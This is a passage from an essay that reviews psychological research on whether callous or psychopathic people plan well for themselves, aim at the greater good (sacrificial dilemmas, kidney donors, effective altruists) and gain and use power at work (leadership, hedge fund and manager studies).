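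However, people with high affective scores did describe themselves as more impulsive in general, and more likely to act rashly when in a very good or very bad mood. This gives some support for a common root, but West and colleagues analysed each facet without removing its overlap with the others. Callous people also tend to have irresponsible lifestyles, and that overlap could explain the entire link with impulsivity. In earlier studies that West and colleagues cite, the interpersonal and affective traits were even associated with better control over hasty responses, and only the lifestyle and antisocial traits were associated with poor control and risky decisions.

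None of this supports the idea that callous people regard their future selves as strangers. But the tests have an important weakness, which is that they don't measure sustained effort. One question asks whether people would prefer £27 today or £28 in 117 days. Choosing the £28 takes no effort, whereas finishing a degree takes effort every week for years, so someone could score as patient and still abandon one plan after another.

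### How philosophers have used the evidence

Philosophers have often built large theories about psychopaths on a few small studies. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, cites Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths's complaint that philosophers have relied too heavily on the work of one psychologist, James Blair. In the 1990s, Blair asked imprisoned psychopaths whether various acts would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. Most people, including three-year-olds, say that hitting a classmate would still be wrong but that talking in class would be fine. Blair's psychopaths tended to say that everything would still be wrong. He suggested that they wanted to seem reformed to get out sooner, but many philosophers concluded that psychopaths can't grasp the distinction.

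Later researchers got different results. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores then sorted the acts about as well as the others. Levy reasonably objects that this made the task easier and tested what the prisoners thought other people believe. He also points out that prisoners with high scores for the affective facet still did worse. But Garcia reports that when Julia Marshall and colleagues combined the available studies in 2018, they found only a very weak link between psychopathy and poor moral judgement. Kennett links psychopaths' failures of planning to a failure to understand moral rules, so if they mostly do understand the rules, there is less for a common root to explain.

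Brain research has been no more consistent. Sackris describes two reviews that pooled scans of psychopaths and had 16 publications in common. One found reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. The other reproduced none of the first review's findings. Researchers who trace psychopathy to a single brain region can probably find a study to support them, whichever region they choose.

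The anecdotes have a similar problem. Levy and Wonderly both quote the same rapist from Hare's book, who couldn't understand his victims' fear. He said he had been scared himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". The robbery for beer and the would-be chef, surgeon, pilot and architect also come from that book. Hare presumably chose these cases because they were striking, so they show that some psychopaths are very careless of their own interests, but not how many. He also met most of them in prison, and callous people who plan ahead are less likely to end up there.

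### Callous people who control themselves

Researchers could learn more by changing one kind of concern and checking whether the other changes too. Sebalo and colleagues describe a study of 35 people with drug problems who became more willing to wait for money after imagining themselves in the future. In another study, prisoners who watched someone choose a later reward made more patient choices for up to a month. If prudence and concern for others share a root, exercises like these should also make people more generous towards strangers, and practising compassion should lead people to save more. Nobody seems to have tested this in the studies that Sebalo and colleagues reviewed.

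A better test of how callousness affects the pursuit of large goals would follow callous people with good impulse control over many years. There should be enough of them to study. The two PCL-R factors correlate at about .5. If callousness and impulsivity did the same in the general population, and both followed a bell curve, about one in six of the most callous tenth of people would be less impulsive than average. If the two traits were unrelated, half would be.

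Researchers would have to choose these people only for their lack of concern, not for their criminal records or career plans, so that the selection didn't predetermine the result. They would then compare them with warm people who had equally good impulse control, and record over the decades who saved money, looked after their health and finished what they began. Such long studies are feasible. One that Sebalo and colleagues include followed 411 men in Britain from the age of 18 to 56, and found that those who preferred to receive money immediately went on to have slightly more convictions. It measured their patience with a single question at each of three ages, so a new study would need better tests of patience as well as a measure of callousness.

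If Watson is right, callous people with lasting self-control should be very rare, and many who seemed to have it at 25 should have lost it by 45. If concern for one's future depends more loosely on concern for others, the callous group should save less and abandon more projects than the warm group, even if both started with equal impulse control. If the two have separate causes, the callous group should do just as well for themselves, at least in projects that don't depend on other people's trust.

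## Whether people low in empathy aim at the greater good

A callous person who plans carefully for his own future might still do nothing for anyone else. But if Bloom is right that empathy distorts choices about large numbers of people, someone with less empathy should find it easier to put the interests of a large group before those of a small one. Psychologists first tested this by asking people whether they would kill one person to save several. More recently they have studied people who give strangers a kidney or a large share of their income.

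### Killing one person to save five

In one moral dilemma, you are the captain of a small submarine under an iceberg. An explosion has cut the oxygen supply and injured one of the six crew, who may die anyway. If you shoot him, the rest of you will have just enough air to reach the surface; otherwise, everyone will die.

In what psychologists call a sacrificial dilemma, killing one person would save several others. Utilitarians, who think the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, would usually accept the killing. But Bartels and Pizarro (2011) note in *The mismeasure of morals* that as many as 90 per cent of people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save others.

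Bartels and Pizarro gave 208 students 14 dilemmas, including the submarine one, along with questionnaires on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and the feeling that life is meaningless. Students who scored higher on any of the three questionnaires were more willing to sacrifice someone, with correlations of .38 for psychopathy, .35 for Machiavellianism and .21 for meaninglessness. After the researchers adjusted for the overlap between the questionnaires, only psychopathy and Machiavellianism still predicted the answers.

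Bartels and Pizarro warn against taking this as evidence that callous people serve large numbers better, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. A student may choose to shoot because she cares about everyone on board, or because killing doesn't bother her much. Other studies have found that people who think things through carefully are also more likely to accept sacrificing some people to save more.

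The results for the separate dilemmas suggest that some of the callous students may have been thinking of their own survival. In nine of the 14 stories, as in the submarine story, the person choosing will die too unless somebody else does. The correlation with psychopathy averages .27 in those nine and .15 in the other five, where the chooser is safe, though the stories also differ in other ways.

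Several studies of prisoners and psychiatric patients found no reliable link between psychopathy and approving of sacrificing some people to save more. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that participants may have hidden their views in case their answers affected their treatment or release. If so, it is unclear how strong the link is among people with severe psychopathy.

### Whether the answer reflects concern for everyone

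Kahane, Everett and colleagues (*'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, 2015) reasoned that people who sacrifice one person to save five because they care about everyone should show that concern elsewhere too. They tested this in four online studies of 190 to 283 Americans each.

In the first study, people who accepted sacrifice were more forgiving of ordinary dishonesty at work, such as an executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year (r = .25). In the second, participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus, which they could keep or give anonymously to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who accepted sacrifice said they would give slightly less (r = −.12). People with higher psychopathy scores also said they would give less, and this link was stronger (r = −.24). With psychopathy held constant, accepting sacrifice predicted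 neither smaller nor larger gifts.

The second study also tested directly whether self-interest affected people's answers. Participants with higher psychopathy scores said they would be more likely to carry out the killing if it would save them too than if it would save only others. Participants with low scores gave about the same answer in both cases.

In the fourth study, some questions set the greater good against people's own interests, such as whether to buy a car or give the money to disaster victims, and others against their attachments, such as whether to save one's mother or an important peacemaker. People higher in psychopathy were a little less willing to make personal sacrifices (r = .15), but also a little less inclined to put family and country first (r = .19).

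This gives Bloom's argument some support. People who feel less for others seem to favour those close to them less, but they don't show more concern for strangers instead, and they still favour themselves. For example, a health minister with this profile might refuse to give her home town priority for scarce vaccines but still reserve a dose for herself.

The fourth study also offered participants a real bonus of up to a dollar, which they could keep or give to a charity that saves lives. Neither psychopathy nor any of the moral judgements predicted how much they gave. The average gift was about a third of a dollar, and 41 per cent gave nothing, so the test may have been too small to reveal a difference. The result is still a reason for caution about the findings from the imaginary $100.

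### Replies from the defenders of sacrifice

*Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018) objects that Kahane and colleagues changed the definition of a utilitarian judgement. It uses process dissociation, which measures separately how much people mind causing harm and how much weight they give to saving the larger number. A nurse might hate the thought of killing and still think that five deaths are worse than one, and a simple yes or no would not show both attitudes.

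Kahane and his colleagues accept that the method is an advance. But they point out that people can prefer five lives to one in an emergency without giving up anything themselves or choosing between strangers and friends, so this preference isn't evidence of impartial concern. They also think callous people accept sacrificing one person mainly because harming someone disturbs them less, rather than because they care more about the number saved. The nurse and the callous captain would then both prefer saving five people to saving one, but only the nurse would need a strong reason to overcome her reluctance to do harm.

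Another reply is that a bad person can be right. *Sometimes psychopaths get it right* (Paytas, 2014) defends utilitarian answers against the suspicion raised by Bartels and Pizarro's results. Bartels and Pizarro agree that the character of a theory's supporters can't settle whether the theory is true. They also allow that emotionally detached people may be better able to act for the greater good in situations like those in the dilemmas. But such situations are rare, and someone who could shoot the injured sailor wouldn't necessarily spend twenty years making submarines safer.

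### Two parts of utilitarianism

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Kahane and others introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two attitudes separately. People rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five statements cover impartial beneficence, which means helping everyone equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice. An example is that it is wrong to keep money we don't really need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere. The other four cover instrumental harm, which means harming some people for a greater good, such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

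The researchers wrote 94 candidate statements, consulted 11 moral philosophers, including Peter Singer, and used the answers of 960 people to choose the final nine. They then gave the scale and several other measures to another 282 people. The correlations were as follows.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.09 (not significant) | .30 |
| Empathic concern | .33 | −.16 |
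| Feeling close to all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Share of an imaginary bonus given to charity | .40 | .03 (not significant) |
| Protecting the environment for future people | .14 | −.21 |

People with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm some people for the benefit of others (instrumental harm), but no more inclined to want everyone's good (impartial beneficence). People with more empathic concern were less willing to do harm and cared more about everyone's good. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a study of a French version of the scale, found almost the same pattern. Psychopathy correlated at .28 with instrumental harm and .01 with impartial beneficence, while empathic concern correlated at −.15 and .29.

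These correlations are modest. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of .33 means that about 61 per cent of people with above-average empathic concern are also above average in impartial beneficence. Many people with high empathic concern think they should help those close to them first, and some with low empathic concern think distance shouldn't matter. The correlations also can't show whether a person who lost empathic concern would become less impartial.

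The two attitudes were only weakly correlated in the general public (.14), but strongly correlated (.75) among 81 people with graduate training or jobs in moral philosophy. Philosophers who accept utilitarianism tend to accept both parts of it, presumably because they have followed the theory to its conclusions. This reasoning can lead people to accept harm even if they are not callous.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

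Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studies people who donate a kidney to a stranger. If empathy made people favor those close to them, these donors should be fairly low in empathy.

*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 other people of similar age, sex and education. The donors scored higher on impartial beneficence, and each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds that a participant was a donor by 65 per cent. Scores on instrumental harm made no difference to those odds.

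On the triarchic model's questionnaire, donors differed from non-donors most clearly in meanness, the callous part of psychopathy. Each extra point of meanness was associated with about 83 per cent lower odds of being a donor, though a point is a large step on that scale. The groups did not differ significantly in boldness or disinhibition, so the donors don't seem to have been unusually fearless people who found surgery easy.

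How much empathy the donors have depends on how researchers measure it. In the 2026 study by Law and colleagues, organ donors reported more empathic concern than ordinary people. But Marsh told Medical Xpress (2023) that the donors in a 2023 study, a broader group that included liver, bone marrow and stem cell donors, "don't even report higher levels of empathy". She thought they simply valued the well-being of strangers. The two results may not conflict, because the groups were different and questionnaires about "empathy" often mix several things. If Marsh is right, many of these donors resemble the surgeon with strong moral concern more than someone overwhelmed by other people's pain.

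Brain scans suggest that at least some donors do share others' pain. Kristen Brethel-Haurwitz led a study, described by the British Psychological Society, that recorded the brain activity of 25 kidney donors and 27 similar people while they felt pain and while they watched a stranger in pain. The two patterns overlapped more in the donors. Overlapping activity is only indirect evidence of shared feeling, and the groups were small. But people may describe themselves as kinder than they are on questionnaires, and scans avoid that problem.

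Marsh and Kruti Vekaria also measured social discounting, the tendency to value people's welfare less the more socially distant they are. According to Georgetown University (2017), they gave 21 kidney donors and 39 other people a computer task about sacrificing for people at different social distances. Most people are much less generous to strangers than to close friends, but the donors' generosity fell much less.

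The donors' impartiality doesn't seem to lead them to neglect their friends. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied 59 kidney donors and the friend or relative closest to each. These friends and relatives reported relationships as good as other people's and were unusually generous themselves.

The donors are a highly selected group, however. They volunteered for an operation and then for research. Transplant centres also screen volunteers, which may exclude some people with psychopathic traits. Donating a kidney could also change how people see themselves, so some of the concern they report may have developed afterwards.

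### Effective altruists

Effective altruists are a better test of whether people can arrive at impartial goals with less emotion, because their movement urges people to follow evidence rather than sympathy. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined the moral values of the same effective altruists, organ donors and ordinary people as the 2026 study.

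Both groups of altruists scored higher than ordinary people on impartial beneficence, and the effective altruists scored highest. Both also expressed more moral concern for strangers, groups that many people look down on, and villains. The organ donors expressed as much concern for friends and family as ordinary people did, but the effective altruists expressed less.

The effective altruists were also much more willing to accept instrumental harm, scoring 0.96 standard deviations above ordinary people and 1.18 above the organ donors. If scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist accepts such harm more readily than about 83 per cent of ordinary people. This surprised the researchers, because the movement's founding texts reject harming people for the greater good.

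Callousness doesn't seem to explain why effective altruists are willing to accept harming some people to help others. In the 2026 study, they did not differ significantly from ordinary people in empathic concern or psychopathy, though they tended to score a little lower on most measures of empathy. According to a forum discussion, *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA*, a 2018 survey of the movement also measured empathic concern and "nothing jumped out". The effective altruists in the 2026 study did enjoy hard thinking more than other people. They probably reached their views on harm much as the philosophers did, by taking an argument seriously. Their willingness to accept such harm could make it harder for them to win allies, since people have less trust in leaders who accept it.

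Results on cognitive empathy conflict. The effective altruists did worse than ordinary people at recognising emotions in written statements. But in an international survey of 536 people, summarised in *Other data*, an online collection of research on donors, those who had pledged a tenth of their lifetime income to effective charities were better than others at recognising fearful faces. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that they also had wider moral concern and were more open-minded. The two groups overlap, so the difference may come from the tests. Neither study found that people have to be callous to give on a large scale.

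Most people lack at least one of the two attitudes that effective altruism combines. Lucius Caviola and other psychologists measure these separately, as expansive altruism (wanting to help people however distant) and effectiveness focus (wanting to help as much as possible). In an online comment, Gates quotes results from about 250 people, of whom only 14 per cent averaged at least 5 out of 7 on both scales and 3 per cent at least 6.

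The organ donors scored high on the first scale but lower than ordinary people on the second. They still chose the more effective charity more often than ordinary people did. They seem to have cared about results without thinking of themselves as maximisers. In the general public, too, empathy predicted impartial and effective giving better than reasoning did.

### Caring about people who don't exist yet

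Limited evidence suggests that people low in empathy tend to be less concerned about future people. Bloom's account suggests that low empathy might help most here, because the spotlight of empathy leaves future people out altogether.

In the Oxford study, participants rated how important it was to protect the environment for the sake of future humans. People who accepted instrumental harm gave lower ratings, and those who favoured impartial beneficence gave slightly higher ones. Kahane and his colleagues suspect that the instrumental harm scale partly measures indifference to damage in general. Their 2015 research also included four questions on duties to distant people, one of which was about making sacrifices for future generations. People with higher psychopathy scores agreed less with the four as a whole (r = −.17).

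People can agree that the environment matters without giving anything up, and the average answer was 5.87 out of 7, so the question hardly separates people who would make sacrifices from people who wouldn't. It also doesn't measure how far ahead they were looking. Someone who pictures her grandchildren may agree as strongly as someone who thinks about the next ten thousand years, and the two might want very different policies. A better test would ask people to give up real money for benefits that arrive after everyone they know has died.

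### Wanting to help and helping well

Even without these weaknesses, the studies would mainly show which goals people adopt, and would show much less about whether people achieve them.

A principle that people endorse on a questionnaire may have little effect on how they donate. Law and colleagues gave participants 16 choices between a charity that did a great deal of good, for example by saving lives, and one that did less. One choice, picked at random, decided where a real dollar went. Among both effective altruists and organ donors, people who agreed more strongly with impartial beneficence were no more likely to choose the better charity. Effective altruists with a wider circle of moral concern did choose it more often, so some attitudes predict better choices.

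Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, estimate that the best charities do hundreds of times more good than typical ones. Suppose one donor gives $5,000 to a typical charity and another gives $100 to one that is 200 times as effective. The second donor does four times as much good, even if she cares less and sacrifices far less. Many donors don't know that charities differ this much, and they wouldn't learn it just by caring more.

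The donation task also told participants what each charity achieved, whereas someone who wants to rid a continent of a disease has to find out what works. Kidney donors need great generosity, but surgeons and hospitals organise almost everything else. Researchers would learn more by comparing people who already share a large goal. For example, they could measure the empathic concern of managers who run similar vaccination programmes on similar budgets, then count how many children each programme reaches.

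The studies also provide little evidence about whether callous people succeed. A businessman who scores very low on impartial beneficence presumably doesn't aim at everyone's good, but he may still be very skilled at building a company.

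## Whether callous people gain power at work and use it well

Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence, which is gaining power, from leadership effectiveness, which is using it well. The same trait can help with the first and hurt the second. An engineer who takes credit for her colleagues' ideas may win a promotion, then find that nobody on her new team shares ideas with her.

### Who gets promoted

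*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 independent samples in which researchers had measured people's psychopathic tendencies. People with stronger tendencies were more likely to become leaders, but the correlation was weak.

A weak correlation between psychopathic tendencies and success at work makes very little difference to any one promotion. Suppose the correlation is .07, so that the tendencies account for about half of one per cent of the variation in who gets ahead. Two candidates have equally good records, but one has average psychopathic tendencies and the other has stronger tendencies than about 98 per cent of people. If both the tendencies and success follow a bell curve, the second candidate will come out ahead roughly 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the tendencies made no difference.

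This small advantage seems limited to men. Among women, Landay and colleagues found almost no link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader.

The advantage may also have little to do with callousness. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms point out that psychopathy combines a lack of care for others with boldness, and that boldness can make a leader attractive. Narcissists are also more likely than others to become leaders, and their extraversion explains why. Callous people may also try harder for promotion. Mahadevan and Jordan surveyed 591 people for *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (2025) and found, after allowing for how much people wanted to be liked, that those high in dark traits generally wanted status more than others did. If they apply for more senior posts, they will get more of them without being better at winning any particular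 one.

Most studies of leaders measure personality and position at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*. They used personality questionnaires that American students had filled in at university or business school, and contacted the same people about 14 years later to find out how much power they had at work. The first study covered 457 people, who described their own rank and influence. The second covered another 214, and two to four colleagues of each person also rated that person's influence.

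Disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, had almost no relation to later power, with coefficients of .05 in the first study and .02 in the second. Extraverts did gain more power (.25 and .24). Disagreeable people did no better in companies with a combative culture, and moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones.

These results rule out a large advantage but not a small one. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from −.04 to .14 and from −.12 to .15, so a true value of .07 would fit both studies, and Anderson and colleagues don't contradict Landay and colleagues. Disagreeableness also doesn't include boldness, so if boldness gives psychopathic people their slight advantage, disagreeable people shouldn't have that advantage.

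Colleagues in the second study also described how each person behaved, and their descriptions suggest why disagreeableness made no difference. People who intimidated others tended to have more power (r = .21), but so did people who were helpful and generous (r = .36). Disagreeable people intimidated others more and helped them less. The researchers estimated that each standard deviation of disagreeableness raised power by .11 standard deviations through intimidation and lowered it by .16 through lack of generosity, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

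This explanation is plausible, but the study measured behaviour and power at the same time, so some people may intimidate others because they already have power over them. If the explanation is right, though, a callous person who remembered to help his colleagues could gain from both kinds of behaviour, as Hume's sensible knave would hope to. The disagreeable people in the study mostly didn't do this, perhaps because helping people for years is hard work for someone who doesn't care about them.

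Anderson and colleagues leave open why so many people still believe that nastiness pays. One possible reason is that disagreeable people reach the top about as often as agreeable ones, so people see many of them in power. Power can also make people disagreeable, so some bosses may have become unpleasant only after they were promoted.

### Psychopathic managers under a clinician's eye

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reports on 203 people whom seven American companies had chosen for management training. Paul Babiak, an industrial psychologist, assessed them with the PCL-R, the checklist that psychologists use in prisons. Most had hardly any psychopathic traits, and 80 per cent scored between 0 and 3 out of 40. But eight people, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more, the usual cutoff for psychopathy. When the researchers converted the scores to those of a shorter checklist,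 3 per cent of the managers reached the equivalent cutoff, compared with 0.2 per cent of a large community sample.

Within the companies, however, psychopathy scores did not correlate significantly with rank or predict whether a company had marked someone as having high potential. Perhaps psychopathic people find it easier to get into management but no easier to climb once there. Eight people are too few to establish this, and the managers may not be typical, because the companies had hired Babiak as a consultant, in some cases to deal with teams in trouble.

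The companies had also collected ratings from five to ten people who worked with each manager. Managers with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings for communication (a correlation of .33), strategic thinking (.30) and creativity (.27). They got much worse ratings for managing people (−.49) and working in a team (−.71), and their bosses gave them poorer performance appraisals (−.41). Nine managers scored 25 or more. Two of them were vice-presidents and two were directors, but the nine as a group had significantly worse appraisals than the other managers.

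So these managers seemed impressive when they presented a plan and disappointing when they had to carry it out with others. A good presentation may win the budget for a large project, but people still have to work together to complete it. The size of the correlations is less certain, because Babiak was the only rater and had talked to the bosses, colleagues and subordinates of the people he scored. If a boss complained to him about a manager, the complaint could have raised the manager's psychopathy score as well as lowering the appraisal.

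### How well they perform

In the larger reviews, psychopathic people also perform worse, though estimates of how much worse differ. Landay and colleagues found a weak negative link between psychopathic tendencies and effectiveness as a leader. They found a moderate negative link with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people with a shared purpose and take an interest in each person's development. Leaders who care about nobody may find it hard to take that interest.

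*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples, totaling 43,907 participants, to study job performance and harmful conduct such as theft, bullying and sabotage. After correcting for unreliable measurement, it found these correlations.

| Trait | Job performance | Harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.10 | .07 |
| Machiavellianism | −.07 | .25 |
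| Narcissism | −.03 (not significant) | .43 |

Together the three traits explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in performance, far less than intelligence tests do. They explained about 28 per cent of the variation in harmful conduct, and narcissism accounted for most of that.

Psychopathy had surprisingly little connection with harmful conduct. One reason may be the jobs that people in these studies did. Of the 146 samples that measured performance or harmful conduct, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from management. Psychopathy had a weaker link with harmful conduct in jobs with authority, which included police work. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people who reach such jobs may have better self-control, and that the usual questionnaires may miss their misconduct. For example, a psychopathic police officer might never steal from the station but might provoke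 a suspect to get an excuse to hit him.

Roth and Klehe (2025) found larger effects in a more recent review, *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, which pooled 166 samples with 49,350 participants. They concluded that psychopathy substantially lowers performance of the job itself, makes people less likely to help out beyond their duties, and makes them more likely to do harm. The strength of these links varied with age, time in the organisation, rank and the researchers' methods. This review deserves more weight than the earlier one because it deals only with psychopathy and includes more than a decade of newer research.

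Much like Socrates and Hobbes, O'Boyle and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of other people's trust and help. The explanation is reasonable, but the reviews provide little direct evidence for it. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* notes that Roth and Klehe had no data on trust or fairness between colleagues, so they couldn't test whether broken trust was the cause. Psychopathic employees may instead do badly because they miss deadlines.

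The evidence is more mixed for Machiavellian leaders, who are supposed to plan better. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of data from more than half a million participants. These leaders tended to make life worse for the people below them but were not consistently better or worse off for it themselves.

### What a rating measures

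Most of this evidence on performance is opinion. According to Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), Landay and colleagues relied on ratings from supervisors, colleagues and subordinates, as well as leaders' ratings of themselves. Self-ratings are a particular problem with dark traits because narcissistic leaders rate themselves as more effective than other leaders do, while the people around them see no difference in effectiveness.

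Other people's ratings have their own biases. In the analysis by Landay and colleagues, men with psychopathic tendencies were rated slightly more effective than other men, while women with these tendencies were rated less effective than other women. Callousness seems unlikely to improve men's work and damage women's. Harms thinks people excuse bad behaviour in men and punish it in women. If so, ratings partly measure how far people tolerate a leader, which matters to someone who needs allies but isn't the same as getting results.

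Ratings also measure how well people serve their employer's goals, whereas instrumental effectiveness is about achieving one's own. A purchasing manager who takes bribes from suppliers for ten years and retires to the villa he wanted has achieved his goal, even though he served his employer badly. Evidence that psychopathic employees steal more and help less is therefore poor evidence that they fail to get what they want.

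This objection is weaker when the goal is large. The owner of a company that makes cheap vaccines needs the company to work well, and he can't achieve that by cheating it, so his team's performance is a fair measure of his success. Iris Kranefeld studied how team performance depends on a leader's power and meanness, the callous part of psychopathy. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) reports that teams did worse under leaders who were both mean and powerful, whereas a ruthless founder would hope that power lets him put his ruthlessness to use.

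### Hedge fund managers

Investment returns are a more objective measure than ratings. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner studied 101 managers of hedge funds, which invest large sums for institutions and wealthy clients. They looked for signs of dark traits in how the managers spoke and moved in promotional interviews, then compared these signs with the performance of each manager's main fund from 2005 to 2015.

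Hedge funds in one study returned an average of 7.27 per cent a year, but managers high in psychopathic tendencies returned 0.88 percentage points less, according to Fortune (2017). Over ten years, $1 million would grow to about $2.02 million at the average rate and $1.86 million with the more psychopathic managers. Young (2017), in *study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors*, adds that Machiavellianism made no difference to returns. Narcissistic managers took more risk to earn the same amount.

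This result is evidence against the idea that ruthlessness is an advantage in finance, where people might expect it to help most. But it is weaker evidence about callousness than it seems, because the researchers counted erratic emotional expression as one sign of psychopathy, and that sounds more like poor self-control than coldness. A callous manager who spoke calmly might have received a low psychopathy score. Young also points out that the study period included the global financial crisis, so the results might differ in calmer years.

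The study also measured clients' returns, not the managers' own earnings. Hedge fund managers usually charge a fee whether or not they do well, so one who is good at attracting clients can get rich even if the fund's returns are mediocre. As in the companies Babiak studied, a person may be better at persuading others to entrust them with money than at managing it.

### Callousness on its own

Few of these studies separate callousness from boldness and impulsivity. Eisenbarth, Hart and Sedikides (2018), in *Do psychopathic traits predict professional success?*, did so with 439 full-time workers in Britain. They used a short form of Lilienfeld's questionnaire, which gives separate scores for coldheartedness, fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity. They measured material success by each worker's salary, promotions, office size, budget size and number of staff supervised, and by whether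 the worker had a company car.

Coldheartedness was unrelated to material success (.00) and career satisfaction (−.05). People higher in fearless dominance had slightly more of both (.15 and .12), while more impulsive people were less satisfied with their careers (−.13). When the researchers controlled for other personality traits, extraversion predicted success but fearless dominance no longer did. Fearless dominance includes social influence, which overlaps with extraversion, so this adjustment may have removed some of the boldness they wanted to measure.

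Eisenbarth and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which coworkers rated people's work. Self-centred impulsivity predicted worse performance, but coldheartedness didn't. Similarly, Roth and Klehe found in their review that most of the harms were greater for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive kind, than for primary psychopathy, the colder and more calculating kind.

Babiak's results are harder to interpret. Managers who scored high on the affective facet (lack of empathy and remorse) had worse appraisals (−.40) and were much worse team players (−.66). But these managers usually scored high on charm and deceit too. Once the researchers adjusted for this overlap, only charm and deceit still predicted poor ratings for responsibility and performance. With so few high scorers, a statistical adjustment can't reliably separate traits that nearly always occurred together. Still, colleagues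 may have objected to being deceived without much minding a manager's lack of feeling for them.

This evidence suggests that coldness by itself makes little difference to an ordinary career. It doesn't seem to help people rise, though Moulton and Dutton's chief executive believe it does, and it doesn't clearly hold them back. This is a problem both for people who see empathy as a handicap, who would expect cold people to rise faster, and for people who think everyone needs allies, who would expect them to fall behind. However, the British study relied entirely on self-reports, and its measure of material success was not very reliable, which tends to hide real effects.

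Averages may also hide a group of callous people who do well. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe three ways a psychopath might succeed, and each has some support. First, he might have only mild traits. Landay and colleagues found slight curves in all their results, which could mean that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies is best for a leader, although the summary by Landay and Harms credits boldness with the benefit. Second, he might have some other quality that keeps the traits under control. O'Boyle and colleagues suspect that manipulative people who are also highly intelligent may perform extremely well, because they can foresee the consequences of a complicated scheme. Third, he might have a different mixture of traits from psychopaths who fail. Eisenbarth and colleagues' results suggest that fearlessness and impulsivity have opposite effects, so the mixture matters more than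 the total.

### The argument from rare successes

Someone who thinks callousness is an advantage could accept all these findings but object that they are about the wrong people. Very few people ever achieve a large goal. One founder who creates a new industry may change more lives than 10,000 middle managers, so the average callous manager's performance hardly matters. The important question is whether callous people are overrepresented among the handful who succeed on an enormous scale, and no study of ordinary workplaces can answer it.

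The samples are far too small to study enormous success. If it happens to about one person in 30,000, then the 49,350 people in Roth and Klehe's review would include one or two such cases. Anderson and colleagues followed 671 people, who were about 38 years old at the end, and many founders and chief executives have their greatest success later. The measures also don't separate enormous success from ordinary success. An appraisal on a five-point scale gives the same top mark to a good regional manager and to a genius. In the British study, the highest category for staff was "more than 251", so someone with 300 employees would have counted the same as someone with 100,000.

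A weak link can also matter much more at the extremes than in the middle. With the same correlation of .07, someone with stronger psychopathic tendencies than 98 per cent of people has a 56 per cent chance of doing better than average, compared with 50 per cent for someone with average tendencies. That difference is too small to notice. But their chance of reaching a level of success that only one person in 30,000 reaches is about 1.8 times that of someone with average tendencies.

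Callous people could do worse on average and still be overrepresented among the most successful people. Suppose they take bigger gambles than others, such as betraying a partner to get control of a company, and these gambles usually fail. Their average success might be a tenth of a standard deviation lower than other people's, but their results 10 per cent more spread out. If success follows a bell curve, they would then be three times as likely as others to reach a level of success that only one in 30,000 other people reach. The hedge fund study hints that dark traits can widen the spread in this way. Narcissistic managers had more volatile returns, but the study did not find this for psychopathy.

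Or perhaps callousness helps only in combination with other, rarer traits. If one callous person in a hundred is also brilliant, patient and self-controlled, and this gives them an advantage of three standard deviations, the average for all callous people rises by only 0.03 standard deviations. A study would need more than 17,000 callous people and as many other people to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Researchers could therefore keep finding no effect of callousness even if callous people ran most of the world's largest projects.

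This is a serious objection, and the workplace studies can't answer it. They give good evidence about how callousness affects the typical employee but very little about conquerors or founders of great companies. Anderson warned in Medical Xpress (2020) that his results don't directly apply to electoral politics, although he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies.

But the objection only shows that callous people might be overrepresented at the top. The same reasoning works for almost any trait. Perhaps very compassionate people also take unusual risks, such as giving up safe careers to fight a disease or an injustice that others ignore, and are therefore overrepresented among great successes. Without evidence about the people at the top, neither claim is better supported.

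Callousness may be a bad bet for someone who wants to achieve something, even if callous people are more likely to have enormous successes. In the example with the wider spread, they are three times as likely to have an extreme success but about six times as likely to have an equally extreme failure. Biographies seldom cover the failures, who are bankrupt, in prison or forgotten. Most of the great successes would also still belong to people who aren't callous. If one person in twenty is callous, a threefold advantage gives callous people about 14 per cent of the places at the top.

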